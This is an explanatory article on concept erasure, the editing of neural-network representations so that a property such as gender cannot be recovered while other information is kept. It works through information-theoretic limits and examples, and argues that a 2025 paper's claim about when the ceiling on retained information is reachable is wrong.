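# The limits of perfect concept erasure: can a representation lose a concept completely and keep the rest usable?

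## What does it mean to erase a concept from a representation?

Concept erasure is a family of techniques that edit a neural network's internal vectors so that nobody can read one chosen property of the input from them, such as a person's gender or religion, or the style of a text. Everything else in the vectors should stay. The techniques grew out of attempts to remove gender stereotypes from word embeddings, and researchers now apply them to text, medical images, image generators and language models. Properties are mixed together in the vectors, so removing one tends to damage others.

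### Representations and the concepts in them

A neural network turns every input into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. This vector is the representation, X, and for words and texts it is usually called an embedding. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) used an embedding with 300 numbers per word. In this embedding, words with similar meanings lie close together, and differences between vectors track differences in meaning. For example, the vector from "woman" to "man" points in roughly the same direction as the vector from "queen" to "king". The same arithmetic also matched "computer programmer" to men and "homemaker" to women.

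A concept, A, is any property of the input that someone could infer from the vector X. *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a collection of student essays, where the concepts could be the student's country, income and political affiliation. The vector can contain these properties even if the essay doesn't mention them.

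On the simplest account, a representation is a vector formed by adding one vector for each concept. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example with two-number vectors, in which "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3], "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], and "dogs jump" is their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. If this account were exactly right, a concept could be erased by subtracting its vector.

Such directions come from word statistics. Word embeddings learn from how often words appear near one another, and an attribute like feminine or masculine consistently changes which words appear nearby. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which each attribute affects co-occurrence independently, and shows that the attributes then become the main directions of the embedding. The pattern survives even if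 one deletes the co-occurrences of the pairs that exemplify it, such as "king" with "queen". *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that the pattern for the months of the year also survives such deletions, because the use of many other words varies with the season. Removing the most obvious expressions of a concept from the training text is therefore unlikely to remove the concept from the embedding, which is one reason to edit the vectors instead.

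Not every concept is a single direction, though. The months form a circle, and categories can be nested. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) found that the leading directions separate plants from animals before they separate birds from fish. More generally, *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) states that there is no prior reason to expect networks to encode concepts linearly. Concepts can also be correlated in the data, as gender and profession are, and *MANCE* (2026) gives this entanglement as a reason why intervening on one may harm the other.

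### Who wants an erasure function

An erasure function f takes a representation X and returns an erased representation Z = f(X). It can be deterministic or random. It normally does not take the concept A as an input, so it also works on new cases where A is unrecorded.

Fairness is the oldest motive for erasing a concept. A company that screens résumés with a language model, for example, may want the applicant's gender to have no influence on the result. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic details such as a company's name and culture. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. They computed one direction for race and one for gender inside the model, and moved every vector to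 the neutral midpoint along each. The gaps fell to under 1% in most cases and below 2.5% in all. Scores on a general knowledge test dropped only slightly, by under half a percent for two of the models and by 1 to 3.7% for the Gemma-3 models. These results concern the models' decisions and do not establish how much about race a determined reader could still recover from the edited vectors.

The second matter is the important one when a hospital shares data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes hospitals that exchange embeddings of chest X-rays instead of the images. The recipients may use the embeddings to detect a collapsed lung, but the embeddings can also reveal whether a patient has a chest tube, and so a history of invasive treatment. A participating hospital that knows which of its own patients have chest tubes could train a classifier on their embeddings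 and apply it to the embeddings from other hospitals.

Interpretability researchers want erasure for a different purpose, to test whether a model uses a concept. *LEACE* (2023) explains that a model's output can depend on a concept only if its hidden vectors contain information about that concept. Researchers can therefore erase the concept and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *LIBERTy* (2026) measures the concept's effect as the difference between the model's predictions before and after erasure. Its experiments apply this measure only to medical symptoms, which can be absent, because it is unclear what a vector "without" gender or occupation should be. If the erasure covers only linear readers, its success does not by itself show that a decision has stopped relying on the concept, according to *Inference Dynamics* (2026).

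Finally, concept erasure is used to remove dangerous or unwanted knowledge from a language model. The edit usually changes the model's weights instead of applying a separate f to a stored vector, but the problem looks similar. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2025) note in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* that it is easy to destroy the model or to erase nothing at all.

### Measuring what goes and what stays

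*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with four possible representations, x1 to x4, which is enough to define every quantity needed. Representations x1 and x2 belong to group a0, and x3 and x4 belong to group a1. We assume all four are equally likely.

Entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures uncertainty about X in bits, roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify X. Four equally likely points have an entropy of 2 bits. Conditional entropy, H(X|A), is the uncertainty about X that remains after learning A. Knowing the group leaves two candidate points, so 1 bit remains. Mutual information is the difference between the two, I(X;A) = H(X) − H(X|A), which here is 1 bit. It is symmetric, so the point also gives 1 bit about the group, which is all there is to know about the group.

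Now let f merge pairs of points across the groups, sending x1 and x3 to one output, z1, and x2 and x4 to another, z2. A reader who sees z1 knows that it came from x1 or x3 with equal probability, and so can guess the group no better than before. Z and A are statistically independent, meaning that P(Z = z | A = a) is the same for every group a. This holds exactly when I(Z;A) = 0, and it means that no reader, however powerful, can use Z to improve their guess about the group. Z still distinguishes two cases of X, so I(Z;X) = 1 bit, which is half of the original information. No perfect erasure can keep more in this example, because I(Z;X) can then be at most H(X|A).

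Other ways of treating the same four points come out quite differently:

| What f does | Bits kept about the point, I(Z;X) | Bits leaked about the group, I(Z;A) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves all four alone | 2 | 1 |
| Merges x1 with x3, and x2 with x4 | 1 | 0 |
| Merges x1 with x2, and x3 with x4 | 1 | 1 |
| Sends all four to a single value | 0 | 0 |

The third row discards as much information as the second but leaks everything about A, so discarding information does not by itself protect the concept. The last row shows that erasure alone is trivial, because a constant output is independent of A and of everything else. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) points out that infinitely many functions achieve independence, including this one, so a sensible definition must also include a requirement about what survives. Chowdhury and colleagues write it as an optimisation problem, in which f is chosen to maximise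 I(Z;X) while keeping I(Z;A) below some small ε.

That formula does not include a task, which distinguishes concept erasure from the neighbouring field of invariant representation learning. In that field, the engineer knows the task in advance (say, predicting a hiring decision) and looks for a representation that supports it and is free of A. The representation can discard anything the task does not need. An eraser cannot discard information on that basis, because the people who will use Z have not yet specified a task.

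The four points show how much the choice of merger matters. They can be placed at the corners of a square, with x1 below x2 on the left and x3 below x4 on the right. The merger in the second row of the table keeps the distinction between top and bottom, so a customer who needs only that distinction loses nothing. Another customer needs to tell the diagonal pair x1 and x4 from the pair x2 and x3. This task is also unrelated to the group, but after the merger the customer can only guess. Merging along the diagonals instead would preserve the diagonal distinction but lose the one between top and bottom. Both mergers keep exactly 1 bit and leak nothing about the group.

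### Three strengths of erasure, three meanings of "usable"

Perfect erasure is the condition above, I(Z;A) = 0. Linear erasure is a weaker condition. It requires that no linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in Z, predict A better than a guess from the group frequencies. Researchers then say that Z guards A against linear classifiers, which is true exactly when the groups have the same average vector. A representation can meet this condition and still reveal A completely. Suppose that one group lay on one diagonal of the same square and the other group lay on the other diagonal. Both averages would be at the centre, so Z would meet the linear condition without any editing. But a classifier that multiplied the two coordinates, measured from the centre, would identify the group every time.

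Approximate erasure also relaxes the requirement by allowing a little information about the concept to leak. Chowdhury and colleagues define a version that fixes how much information about X must survive, then minimizes the leakage. They consider this adequate for some fairness work, where fair outcomes don't necessarily require removing a concept completely.

"Usable" is just as ambiguous. It can mean information about X, measured in bits as I(Z;X). This is the natural choice when nobody knows the task, but it doesn't measure how easy the information is to use. Shuffling the vectors by any reversible rule preserves every bit, yet may leave a simple classifier unable to use them. "Usable" can also mean accuracy on a particular task Y, which is what most people who deploy a system care about. Or it can mean closeness, the average squared distance between Z and X, on the reasoning that a small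 edit disturbs little. On a square with sides of length 2, the top-and-bottom merger moves each point by 1 unit, so its average squared distance is 1. The diagonal merger needs an average squared distance above 2 to keep its two outputs distinct. The top-and-bottom merger therefore stays closer to X, although both mergers preserve the same number of bits.

Whether a representation can lose a concept completely and keep the rest usable depends on how strong the erasure must be and what "usable" means. If the erasure only has to be linear and "usable" means close to the original, the answer is nearly a plain yes, because there is a formula for the smallest sufficient edit. In the example, perfect erasure removed half of the information, measured in bits. That same erasure has no effect on the task of telling top from bottom, but it removes everything useful for naming the group.

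Much of the field's short history is a series of changes to this choice. Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten word pairs such as "she" and "he", extracted the main direction of their differences, and removed it from words that ought to be neutral. They judged the result on standard word-similarity and analogy tests. In 2020 Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, in *Null It Out*, replaced the hand-picked pairs with a procedure that repeatedly trains a linear classifier to find the concept and projects away the direction it used. After 35 rounds on a common set of word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words had dropped from 100% to 49.3%, while a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) recast the search as a contest between a projection and a classifier, and LEACE replaced the search with a closed-form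 solution in 2023. That same year Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues, who were working on nonlinear readers, ended their paper by calling the minimum loss required for full erasure an open question. The 2025 limits paper, which shares several authors with theirs, addressed that question with tools that Flavio Calmon and other information theorists had developed for data privacy, and gave a bound in bits for finite sets of representations. Saillenfest's paper of September 2026 extends the construction to continuous vectors, under the idealised assumption that one can always tell from X which group it belongs to.

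## When can a concept be removed completely without losing everything else?

In the earlier example, erasing the group from the four points still left one bit, because each point could be merged with a counterpart in the other group. In some representations no such merger is possible, and perfect erasure destroys all the information. Information theorists working on data privacy found the exact condition that separates the two cases for an eraser that sees only X, knows the joint distribution of X and A, and must make Z independent of A.

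### The condition

Each value x of the representation X has a profile, the list of probabilities P(A = a | X = x) for every value a of the concept A. If women wrote 20% of the essays with representation x, the profile of x is 0.2 for women and 0.8 for men. The profiles are the columns of a matrix, P(A|X). An erased representation Z that is independent of A and still informative about X exists if and only if these columns are linearly dependent. This means that some list of numbers v, not all zero, satisfies P(A|X)v = 0. The matrix's null space is the set of all lists that satisfy this equation, including the all-zero list.

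To see why, consider a reader who receives an output z. The reader doesn't know which x produced it, only how likely each candidate is, p(x|z). The eraser used nothing but x, so the reader's best estimate of the concept is the average of the candidates' profiles, weighted by p(x|z). Perfect erasure requires this average to equal P(A) for every z. The original distribution p(x) also averages to P(A), so subtracting one from the other gives

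P(A|X) · (p(x|z) − p(x)) = 0 for every z.

If the null space contains only zero, then p(x|z) = p(x) for every output, and Z carries no information about X.

Suppose there is a non-zero v. Its entries must sum to zero, because every profile sums to one. The eraser can therefore add a small multiple εv to p(x), or subtract it, and still have a valid distribution. It produces two equally likely outputs, one with candidates distributed as p(x) + εv and the other as p(x) − εv. Both outputs imply the same P(A) but different distributions of X. The condition is therefore that two different mixtures of representations must have the same distribution of A.

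In *Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints*, Asoodeh, Diaz and colleagues (2015) credit the second half of this argument to Berger and Yeung, who needed it for an unrelated problem and called the property weak independence. In *Fundamental limits of perfect privacy*, Calmon, Makhdoumi and Médard (2015) reached an equivalent condition using correlations instead.

### Two values, then three

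Let X have two equally likely values, with P(A=1|x) = 0.2 for the first and 0.8 for the second. Suppose that some output z leaves the reader with probability q that X was the second value. Then

P(A=1|z) = 0.2(1 − q) + 0.8q = 0.2 + 0.6q.

Overall, P(A=1) is 0.5, so perfect erasure requires q = 0.5 for every output. This is also the probability of the second value before the reader sees any output. Every Z that is independent of A is therefore independent of X too, so perfect erasure removes the whole bit of information about X.

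Asoodeh and colleagues note that if X has only two values and is correlated with the concept, removing the concept completely leaves X uninformative, however many values the concept has. For example, if a hiring system releases only an accept-or-reject decision, and that decision is correlated with gender, a later step that uses only this decision cannot make it independent of gender and keep it informative.

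If we add a third value with P(A=1|x) = 0.5 and make all three equally likely, an equal mixture of the first two values gives the same distribution of A as the third. The null space consists of the multiples of (1, 1, −2). An eraser can merge the first two values and leave the third unchanged, so that Z shows only whether X is the third value. This keeps 0.92 of the original 1.58 bits, which is the most any perfect eraser can keep here and well below the general ceiling H(X|A) of 1.40 bits.

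No two of the three values have the same profile, so an eraser that kept only the distinctions between values with identical profiles would keep nothing here. Rassouli and Gündüz (2017), in *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation*, proved that perfect erasure can always keep at least those distinctions, and gave the conditions under which it can keep more.

### Finding the best eraser

Their paper also shows how to find the eraser that keeps the most bits. Each output z has a distribution over candidates, p(x|z), and the allowed distributions are those whose profiles average to P(A). They form a polytope, a flat-sided shape with finitely many corners. The goal is to minimise H(X|Z), the uncertainty about X that remains after seeing Z. Entropy is concave, so replacing an output inside the shape by a mixture of outputs at the corners never increases this uncertainty. The search can therefore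 ignore everything except the corners p₁, …, p_K, and choose how often to use each:

minimise Σ wₖH(pₖ), subject to Σ wₖpₖ = p(x) and all wₖ ≥ 0.

The entropies of the corners are fixed numbers, so this is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. In the three-value example, the corners are (½, ½, 0), with an entropy of 1 bit, and (0, 0, 1), with an entropy of 0. The weights must reproduce (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), so w₁ = ⅔ and w₂ = ⅓. The remaining uncertainty is ⅔ of a bit, and 1.585 − 0.667 gives the 0.92 bits above.

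Usually there is a choice of erasers. Rassouli and Gündüz work through a case with four values, which have probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛ and P(A=1|x) of 0.3, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. The overall rate is 0.4625. A pair of values can form a corner only if one lies above this rate and the other below it, which leaves four of the six pairs. The best eraser uses three of them and keeps about 0.9 of the original 1.75 bits. It has to be random, sending the first value to one output 94% of the time and to another 6% of the time. If the aim is instead to minimise the average squared error, the corners stay the same but are scored differently, and the best eraser uses a different set of three pairs.

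### Why a noisy concept can cost more

In the two-value example, X and A share only 0.28 bits, but erasing A removes a full bit. Moving the two probabilities closer together, to 0.49 and 0.51, reduces the shared information to about 0.0003 bits, but perfect erasure still destroys everything. The condition depends only on whether the profiles differ, not by how much.

Suppose x takes ten equally likely values. If A is cleanly encoded, with A = 1 for the first value and A = 0 for the other nine, the eraser can replace the first value with one of the other nine, chosen at random, and leave the others unchanged. Each output then has the same 10% chance of having come from the first value. If A is instead noisy, with P(A=1|x) = 0.2 for five of the values and 0.8 for the other five, the best eraser merges each value from one set with a value from the other.

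| Representation | Bits in X | Bits shared with A | Bits kept | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two values, 0.2 and 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Three values, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Ten values, one clean exception | 3.32 | 0.47 | 2.85 | 0.47 |
| Ten values, noisy halves | 3.32 | 0.28 | 2.32 | 1.00 |

The noisy concept in the last row shares less information with X than the clean one above it, but erasing it removes more than twice as much information from X. When A is clean, it can be determined exactly from X, so the eraser can remove A and nothing else. X only partly predicts the noisy concept, so the eraser has to remove the whole distinction in X that the prediction relies on.

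An eraser that also has access to A can keep more information about X. In the two-value example, the second value is typical of A = 1 and the first is typical of A = 0. The eraser could reveal X for everyone with an atypical value and for a random quarter of those with a typical value, and output "unknown" for the rest. For both values of A, 20% of people would then have the first value revealed and 20% the second. The output Z is therefore independent of A but keeps 0.4 bits of information about X, while the eraser without A kept none. Rassouli and Gündüz prove that an eraser with access to A can always keep some information unless A completely determines X. Most applications can't use such an eraser because A is missing for new cases.

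*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* rules out the noisy case by assuming that the groups share no representations, so that X always determines A. This assumption is plausible for a list of gendered words but less so for essays, since men and women may well write texts with nearly the same embedding. The noisy examples show that reaching the upper bound H(X|A) is not guaranteed.

### The same condition as a statement about correlations

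*Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2017) describes the relation between X and A by a series of correlation strengths. Suppose one person sees X and another sees A. Each converts what they see into a number with mean zero and variance one, choosing their functions to make the two numbers as correlated as possible. The square of this best correlation is the first principal inertia component. They then repeat the process, using only functions uncorrelated with their earlier choices, to get the second component, and so on. All components lie between 0 and 1, and if X takes m values and A takes n, there are min(m, n) − 1 of them.

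Dividing each joint probability P(a, x) by √(P(a)P(x)) gives a matrix whose largest singular value is always 1. Its other singular values are the square roots of the components.

The largest component limits how well anyone can guess one variable from the other. Erasure depends on the smallest. When X has no more values than A, an informative perfect erasure exists if and only if the smallest component is zero. There is then a function f of X, not constant, whose average is zero in every group. An eraser can use f to bias a coin, with

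P(Z = heads | x) = ½ + f(x) / (2 max|f|).

The average of f is zero within each group, so each group gets heads exactly half the time. Z is therefore independent of A, although the coin still depends on x.

If X has more values than A, such a function always exists. A function on X has one free number for each value of X, and requiring its average to be zero in every group imposes one linear equation for each value of A. Since there are more unknowns than equations, the equations have a nonzero solution. In matrix terms, P(A|X) has more columns than rows, so its columns are linearly dependent.

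The two examples fit this account. With two values, the only available function (up to sign) is −1 for the first and +1 for the second. Its correlation with A is 0.6, so the single component is 0.6² = 0.36 and no perfect erasure is possible. With three values, the function proportional to (1, 1, −2) averages zero in both groups. The coin then comes up heads 75% of the time for the first two values and never for the third. It keeps 0.46 bits, exactly half of what the linear program achieves. The coin construction therefore shows that some information can survive, but it can underestimate how much. Calmon and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be loose when X has many values and can shrink towards zero when one value is very rare.

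### Real embeddings have many more values than the concept

If the set of possible representations is finite and larger than the set of concept values, it is always possible to erase the concept perfectly and keep some other information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* justifies this assumption with the example of English word embeddings, which have one vector per word and therefore tens of thousands of values, while a concept such as gender or religion has only a handful. The remaining question is how much of the other information survives.

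Rassouli and Gündüz later showed, in *On Perfect Privacy*, that the best eraser loses at most log₂ r bits, where r is the rank of P(A|X), the number of linearly independent profiles. The rank can't exceed the number of concept values. A vocabulary of 50,000 equally likely words holds 15.6 bits, of which the best eraser loses at most 1 when it perfectly erases a two-valued concept, and at most 5.6 when it erases a writer's country, with 50 possibilities. The bound holds because each corner of the polytope involves at most r values of X, so for a two-valued concept, each output of the best eraser comes from one or two words.

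This guarantee assumes that the eraser uses the exact P(A|X). In a real collection of texts, most vectors occur once and carry one label, so their profiles look like 0 or 1 even if the true probability is 0.7. An eraser fitted to those labels will pair the wrong vectors and may leak information about the concept on new data. The computation is also large, since 50,000 words and a two-valued concept give about 1.25 billion pairs to consider as possible corners.

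The counting argument fails when the concept is continuous, as age is. Rassouli and Gündüz consider a single number X and a concept A that are jointly Gaussian and correlated. The profile of each x is then a bell curve over A, with a fixed width and a centre that moves with x. Two different mixtures of these curves are never identical, so perfect erasure leaves no information about X. Rassouli and Gündüz later showed that if any leakage is allowed, however small, the amount of information that can survive is unlimited. Their construction divides X into extremely fine intervals, numbers them in a short repeating cycle, and releases only the interval's number, much like publishing the last digits of a measurement and hiding the first ones.

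This impossibility does not apply in every case. If X is a vector with several coordinates and is jointly Gaussian with a single continuous concept A, some linear combinations of the coordinates are uncorrelated with A. Because the variables are Gaussian, these combinations are also independent of A, so the eraser can release them without revealing anything about it. Perfect erasure can also preserve a lot of information when the concept is two-valued and X is continuous. Rassouli and Gündüz show that if X is spread evenly over [0, 1] in one group and over [0, 2] in the other, a perfect eraser can keep arbitrarily many bits of information about X.

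### Many copies at once

Calmon and colleagues also consider an eraser that processes n representations together instead of one at a time. Each representation has its own concept value, and all the pairs are drawn independently from the same distribution. The components multiply across copies, so if the smallest component for one copy is λ, the smallest for n copies is λⁿ. They prove that the smallest achievable ratio of leaked bits to kept bits is at most λⁿ. If λ is below 1, the eraser can therefore make the leakage arbitrarily small by processing enough copies together, and still release something informative.

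In the two-value example, suppose the eraser collects the representations of ten people and releases only whether the number of people with the second value is odd or even. This output carries one full bit of information about the representations, but less than 0.00003 bits about the ten people's groups taken together. The leakage is small because the link between representation and group is uncertain for each person, and each of the ten links multiplies the correlation by 0.6. Adding more people reduces the leakage but never to zero, and with ten people the eraser already discards nine of the ten original bits.

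The odd-or-even answer reveals nothing about any one person's group, though, because the other nine people make both answers equally likely. In *Data Disclosure under Perfect Sample Privacy*, Rassouli, Rosas and Gündüz (2019) pursue this more modest goal of releasing collective properties of a dataset while keeping each sample perfectly private. This suits an organisation that publishes statistics, but it does not help a hospital that shares one embedding per patient, since its recipients need to tell the patients apart.

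## How much information must perfect erasure cost?

The best perfect eraser of a two-valued concept loses at most one bit. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* shows that perfect erasure always loses at least I(X;A) bits, the information that the representation shares with the concept. Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues, who presented the paper at the AISTATS conference in 2025, also construct erasers meant to lose no more than this minimum. They are right about the minimum, but they also state that an eraser can reach it only for a narrow class of data. An example with four points shows that an eraser can reach it for some data outside that class too.

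### What the result assumes

The paper makes five assumptions:

1. The eraser sees X and not A. Once X is known, the output then holds no further clue to the concept, so I(Z;A|X) = 0.
2. X and Z take finitely many values, which keeps every entropy finite. For text embeddings, this means treating a very long list of possible vectors as complete.
3. A takes finitely many values. This excludes continuous concepts such as age.
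4. No representation occurs in more than one group, so X determines A.
5. X has more possible values than A, so an informative perfect eraser exists by the counting argument of the previous section.

The fourth assumption matters most. It lets an eraser determine the group of any x and treat each group separately, even though the eraser is not allowed to see A. It also implies H(A|X) = 0, so the mutual information I(X;A) equals the concept's full entropy, H(A). Given this assumption, the fifth excludes only the case where every group consists of a single representation. In that case, X would carry no information beyond the concept, so there would be nothing else to keep.

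### The ceiling

The information that Z holds about X and A together can be split in two orders, and the totals must agree:

I(Z;X) + I(Z;A|X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A).

The term I(Z;A|X) is zero because the eraser sees only X. The term I(Z;A) is zero because the erasure is perfect. This leaves I(Z;X) = I(Z;X|A), which means that Z can only tell a reader about differences within groups. Nothing can reveal more about X than there is to know, so

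I(Z;X) ≤ H(X|A).

The output of a perfect eraser can keep at most H(X|A) bits of information about X. An eraser reaches this limit when H(X|Z,A) = 0, that is, when someone who knows both the output Z and the group A can work out X exactly. Perfect erasure therefore loses at least H(X) − H(X|A) = I(X;A) bits.

The derivation does not need disjoint groups, and the ceiling is no higher if the eraser sees A. In that case I(Z;A|X) can be positive, but it is subtracted in the equation for I(Z;X), so it can only reduce I(Z;X). Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund (2022), in *On the Privacy-Utility Trade-off With and Without Direct Access*, derive the same ceiling for erasers with and without access to A.

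When the groups are disjoint, the minimum information that perfect erasure loses is H(A), the entropy of the concept, regardless of the representation's size. This is one bit for a balanced two-valued concept, 0.47 bits for a 90/10 split, and 2.58 bits for six equally common values.

One bit is a small part of the 15.6 bits in the previous section's vocabulary of 50,000 words, but the loss adds up over several concepts. Erasing ten independent, balanced, two-valued concepts so that no combination of them remains readable is equivalent to erasing one concept with 1,024 values, which removes ten bits and leaves 5.6. If the concepts are correlated, their joint entropy is lower than the sum of their individual entropies, so less information is lost.

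### What a little leakage buys

To describe imperfect erasers, Chowdhury and colleagues use what information theorists call the privacy funnel, and rename it the erasure funnel. It is the function ε(u), the smallest leakage I(Z;A) that any eraser can achieve while keeping at least u bits about X. They take two bounds on it from Calmon and colleagues:

max{0, u − H(X|A)} ≤ ε(u) ≤ u · I(A;X) / H(X).

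The lower bound on leakage stays at zero until u reaches the ceiling H(X|A), then rises by one bit for every extra bit kept. The upper bound is a straight line from the origin. The two bounds meet at full disclosure, where Z keeps all H(X) bits and leaks all I(A;X) bits.

A very crude eraser achieves the upper line. It reveals X with probability u/H(X) and otherwise outputs "withheld", so on average it keeps u bits and leaks a fraction u/H(X) of I(A;X). The best eraser must do at least as well, so the line is only an upper bound on the minimum leakage. The paper's main text nevertheless gives it as the minimum leakage for imperfect erasure. The four equally likely points from the first section, two in each group, are a counterexample. At u = 1 the upper line is half a bit of leakage, but merging the points in pairs, one from each group, keeps one bit and leaks nothing.

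When X determines A, the optimum follows the lower line along its whole length. Zamani and colleagues proved that, for any leakage ε below I(A;X), the most information an eraser can keep is H(X|A) + ε. One way to achieve this is to reveal X with some probability α and otherwise apply a perfect eraser that reaches the ceiling. For the four points, setting α = ½ keeps 1.5 bits and leaks 0.5. The crude eraser would leak 0.75 bits to keep the same amount.

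Each leaked bit therefore allows exactly one extra bit about X to survive. This tradeoff is much worse than in the Gaussian case of the previous section, where any leakage at all allowed unlimited information to survive.

### Groups that match

The simplest perfect eraser in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* applies when the groups' distributions are permutations of one another, meaning that every group has the same number of representations and the same list of probabilities, possibly in a different order. The eraser maps each group one-to-one onto the same set of outputs, and representations from different groups share an output only if they have equal probability.

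The slides for the paper illustrate this with three groups, each containing four representations with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The eraser sends the three representations with probability 0.4 to one output, the three with 0.3 to another, and so on. The outputs then have the same probabilities in every group, so Z is independent of A. Anyone who knows the group can reverse the map, so H(X|Z,A) = 0 and the eraser reaches the ceiling. If the three groups are equally common, X has 3.43 bits, of which the eraser keeps 1.85 and loses 1.58, which equals H(A).

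In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) assume that a reversible function produces X from the concept A and a hidden remainder U that is independent of A. They prove that a deterministic eraser then keeps the same maximum, H(X|A) bits, if its output Z is independent of A and a decoder can rebuild X exactly from Z and A. Their independence assumption is another form of the matching condition, because every group gets its list of probabilities from U. They warn that if U depends on A, an eraser cannot both remove A perfectly and preserve U perfectly.

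### Groups that do not match

Real groups rarely have identical lists of probabilities. When the lists differ, Chowdhury and colleagues choose a common output distribution Q and map each representation to an output at random. The same representation can go to several outputs, with probabilities chosen so that each group's outputs follow Q. Because this distribution is the same for every group, the output contains no information about the concept.

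Many random maps have this property, and they differ in how much they keep. Write Pᵢ for the distribution of X in group i. A random map from Pᵢ to Q defines a joint distribution of X and Z, known as a coupling, and within that group Z keeps

H(Pᵢ) + H(Q) − H(coupling)

bits about X. The first two entropies are fixed once Q is, so the best map is the coupling with the lowest entropy. Information theorists call this the minimum-entropy coupling.

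Finding the minimum-entropy coupling exactly is strongly NP-hard, so there is probably no fast exact algorithm. The paper uses a greedy algorithm from Kocaoglu and colleagues (2017). As *Minimum-Entropy Coupling Approximation Guarantees Beyond the Majorization Barrier* (2023) explains, each step takes the largest remaining probability in each distribution and pairs them, up to the smaller of the two. To couple (0.9, 0.1) with (0.5, 0.5), for example, the algorithm pairs 0.5 of the 0.9 with the first 0.5, then the remaining 0.4 with part of the second 0.5, and finally the 0.1 with the 0.1 left over. The resulting coupling has masses 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

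For two distributions, the greedy coupling's entropy is always within about 0.53 bits of the minimum. Compton (2025), in *Efficient ε-approximate minimum-entropy couplings*, proved that a polynomial-time algorithm can get within any fixed ε of the minimum. The exponent in its running time grows roughly with 1/ε² and includes very large constants, so the result is mainly a theoretical advance. Every valid coupling produces exactly Q, so a poor approximation loses more information about X but leaks none about A.

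The eraser must still choose Q. The paper's objective is to maximise

J(Q) = H(Q) − Σ p(aᵢ) H_min(Pᵢ, Q),

where H_min is the entropy of the best coupling. Nobody has a formula for H_min, which rules out ordinary gradient methods. Chowdhury and colleagues instead use Bayesian optimisation, which evaluates J at a few points, fits a statistical model to the results and uses the model to choose where to look next. They also try each group's own distribution as Q, and found that this often worked better than the search. They describe the best Q for unequal groups as an open question.

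### Unequal groups can reach the ceiling too

Chowdhury and colleagues state that an eraser cannot reach the ceiling unless the groups match. The slides for the paper present matching groups as necessary for perfect erasure itself, but the paper's own method for unequal groups contradicts this.

The narrower claim is also false. Take two equally common groups, each with two representations. In the first group, x1 and x2 each have probability 0.5. In the second, x3 has probability 0.9 and x4 has 0.1. The groups' entropies are 1 bit and 0.47 bits, so the ceiling H(X|A), which is their average, is 0.73 bits.

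If Q copies the first group, x1 and x2 each get an output of their own, and the second group uses the greedy coupling above. The first group then keeps its full bit and the second keeps only 0.11, for an average of 0.55. No other eraser with two outputs does better. But suppose there are three outputs, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1:

| Representation | Goes to z1 | Goes to z2 | Goes to z3 |
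|---|---|---|---|
| x1 (first group, 0.5) | always | never | never |
| x2 (first group, 0.5) | never | 80% | 20% |
| x3 (second group, 0.9) | 5/9 | 4/9 | never |
| x4 (second group, 0.1) | never | never | always |

Both groups now produce z1, z2 and z3 with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so the erasure is perfect. Within each group, every output comes from only one representation. For example, z2 comes from x2 in the first group and x3 in the second. So H(X|Z,A) = 0, and the eraser keeps 0.73 bits, the maximum possible.

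The paper's proof mistakenly assumes that the map is deterministic. Reaching the ceiling requires H(X|Z,A) = 0, and the proof uses a lemma that this holds only if the map is one-to-one within each group. A one-to-one map preserves the list of probabilities, so the groups' lists would have to match. The lemma is correct for deterministic maps, but a random map can split one representation's probability among several outputs and still meet the condition, as long as no two representations from the same group share an output.

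For deterministic maps, the barrier is more severe than the paper suggests. Such a map must send all of a representation's probability to one output, so the first group can give an output a total probability of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the second can give it 0, 0.1, 0.9 or 1. Perfect erasure requires the two totals to match, which is possible only at 0 and 1. A perfect deterministic eraser must therefore send everything to a single output, which preserves no information.

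| Perfect eraser for these groups | Outputs | Bits kept |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 1 | 0 |
| Random, Q copies the second group | 2 | 0.29 |
| Random, Q copies the first group | 2 | 0.55 |
| Random, Q is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 3 | 0.73 |

The construction works for any number of disjoint groups. Each group is represented by a stick of length one, cut into segments whose lengths are the probabilities of the group's representations. In this example, the first stick has a cut at 0.5 and the second has one at 0.9. Laying the sticks side by side and extending every cut across all of them divides each stick into pieces of length 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. To erase x, the construction picks a random point on x's segment and releases the number of the piece containing that point. Each piece has the same probability for every group and lies within a single segment of each stick.

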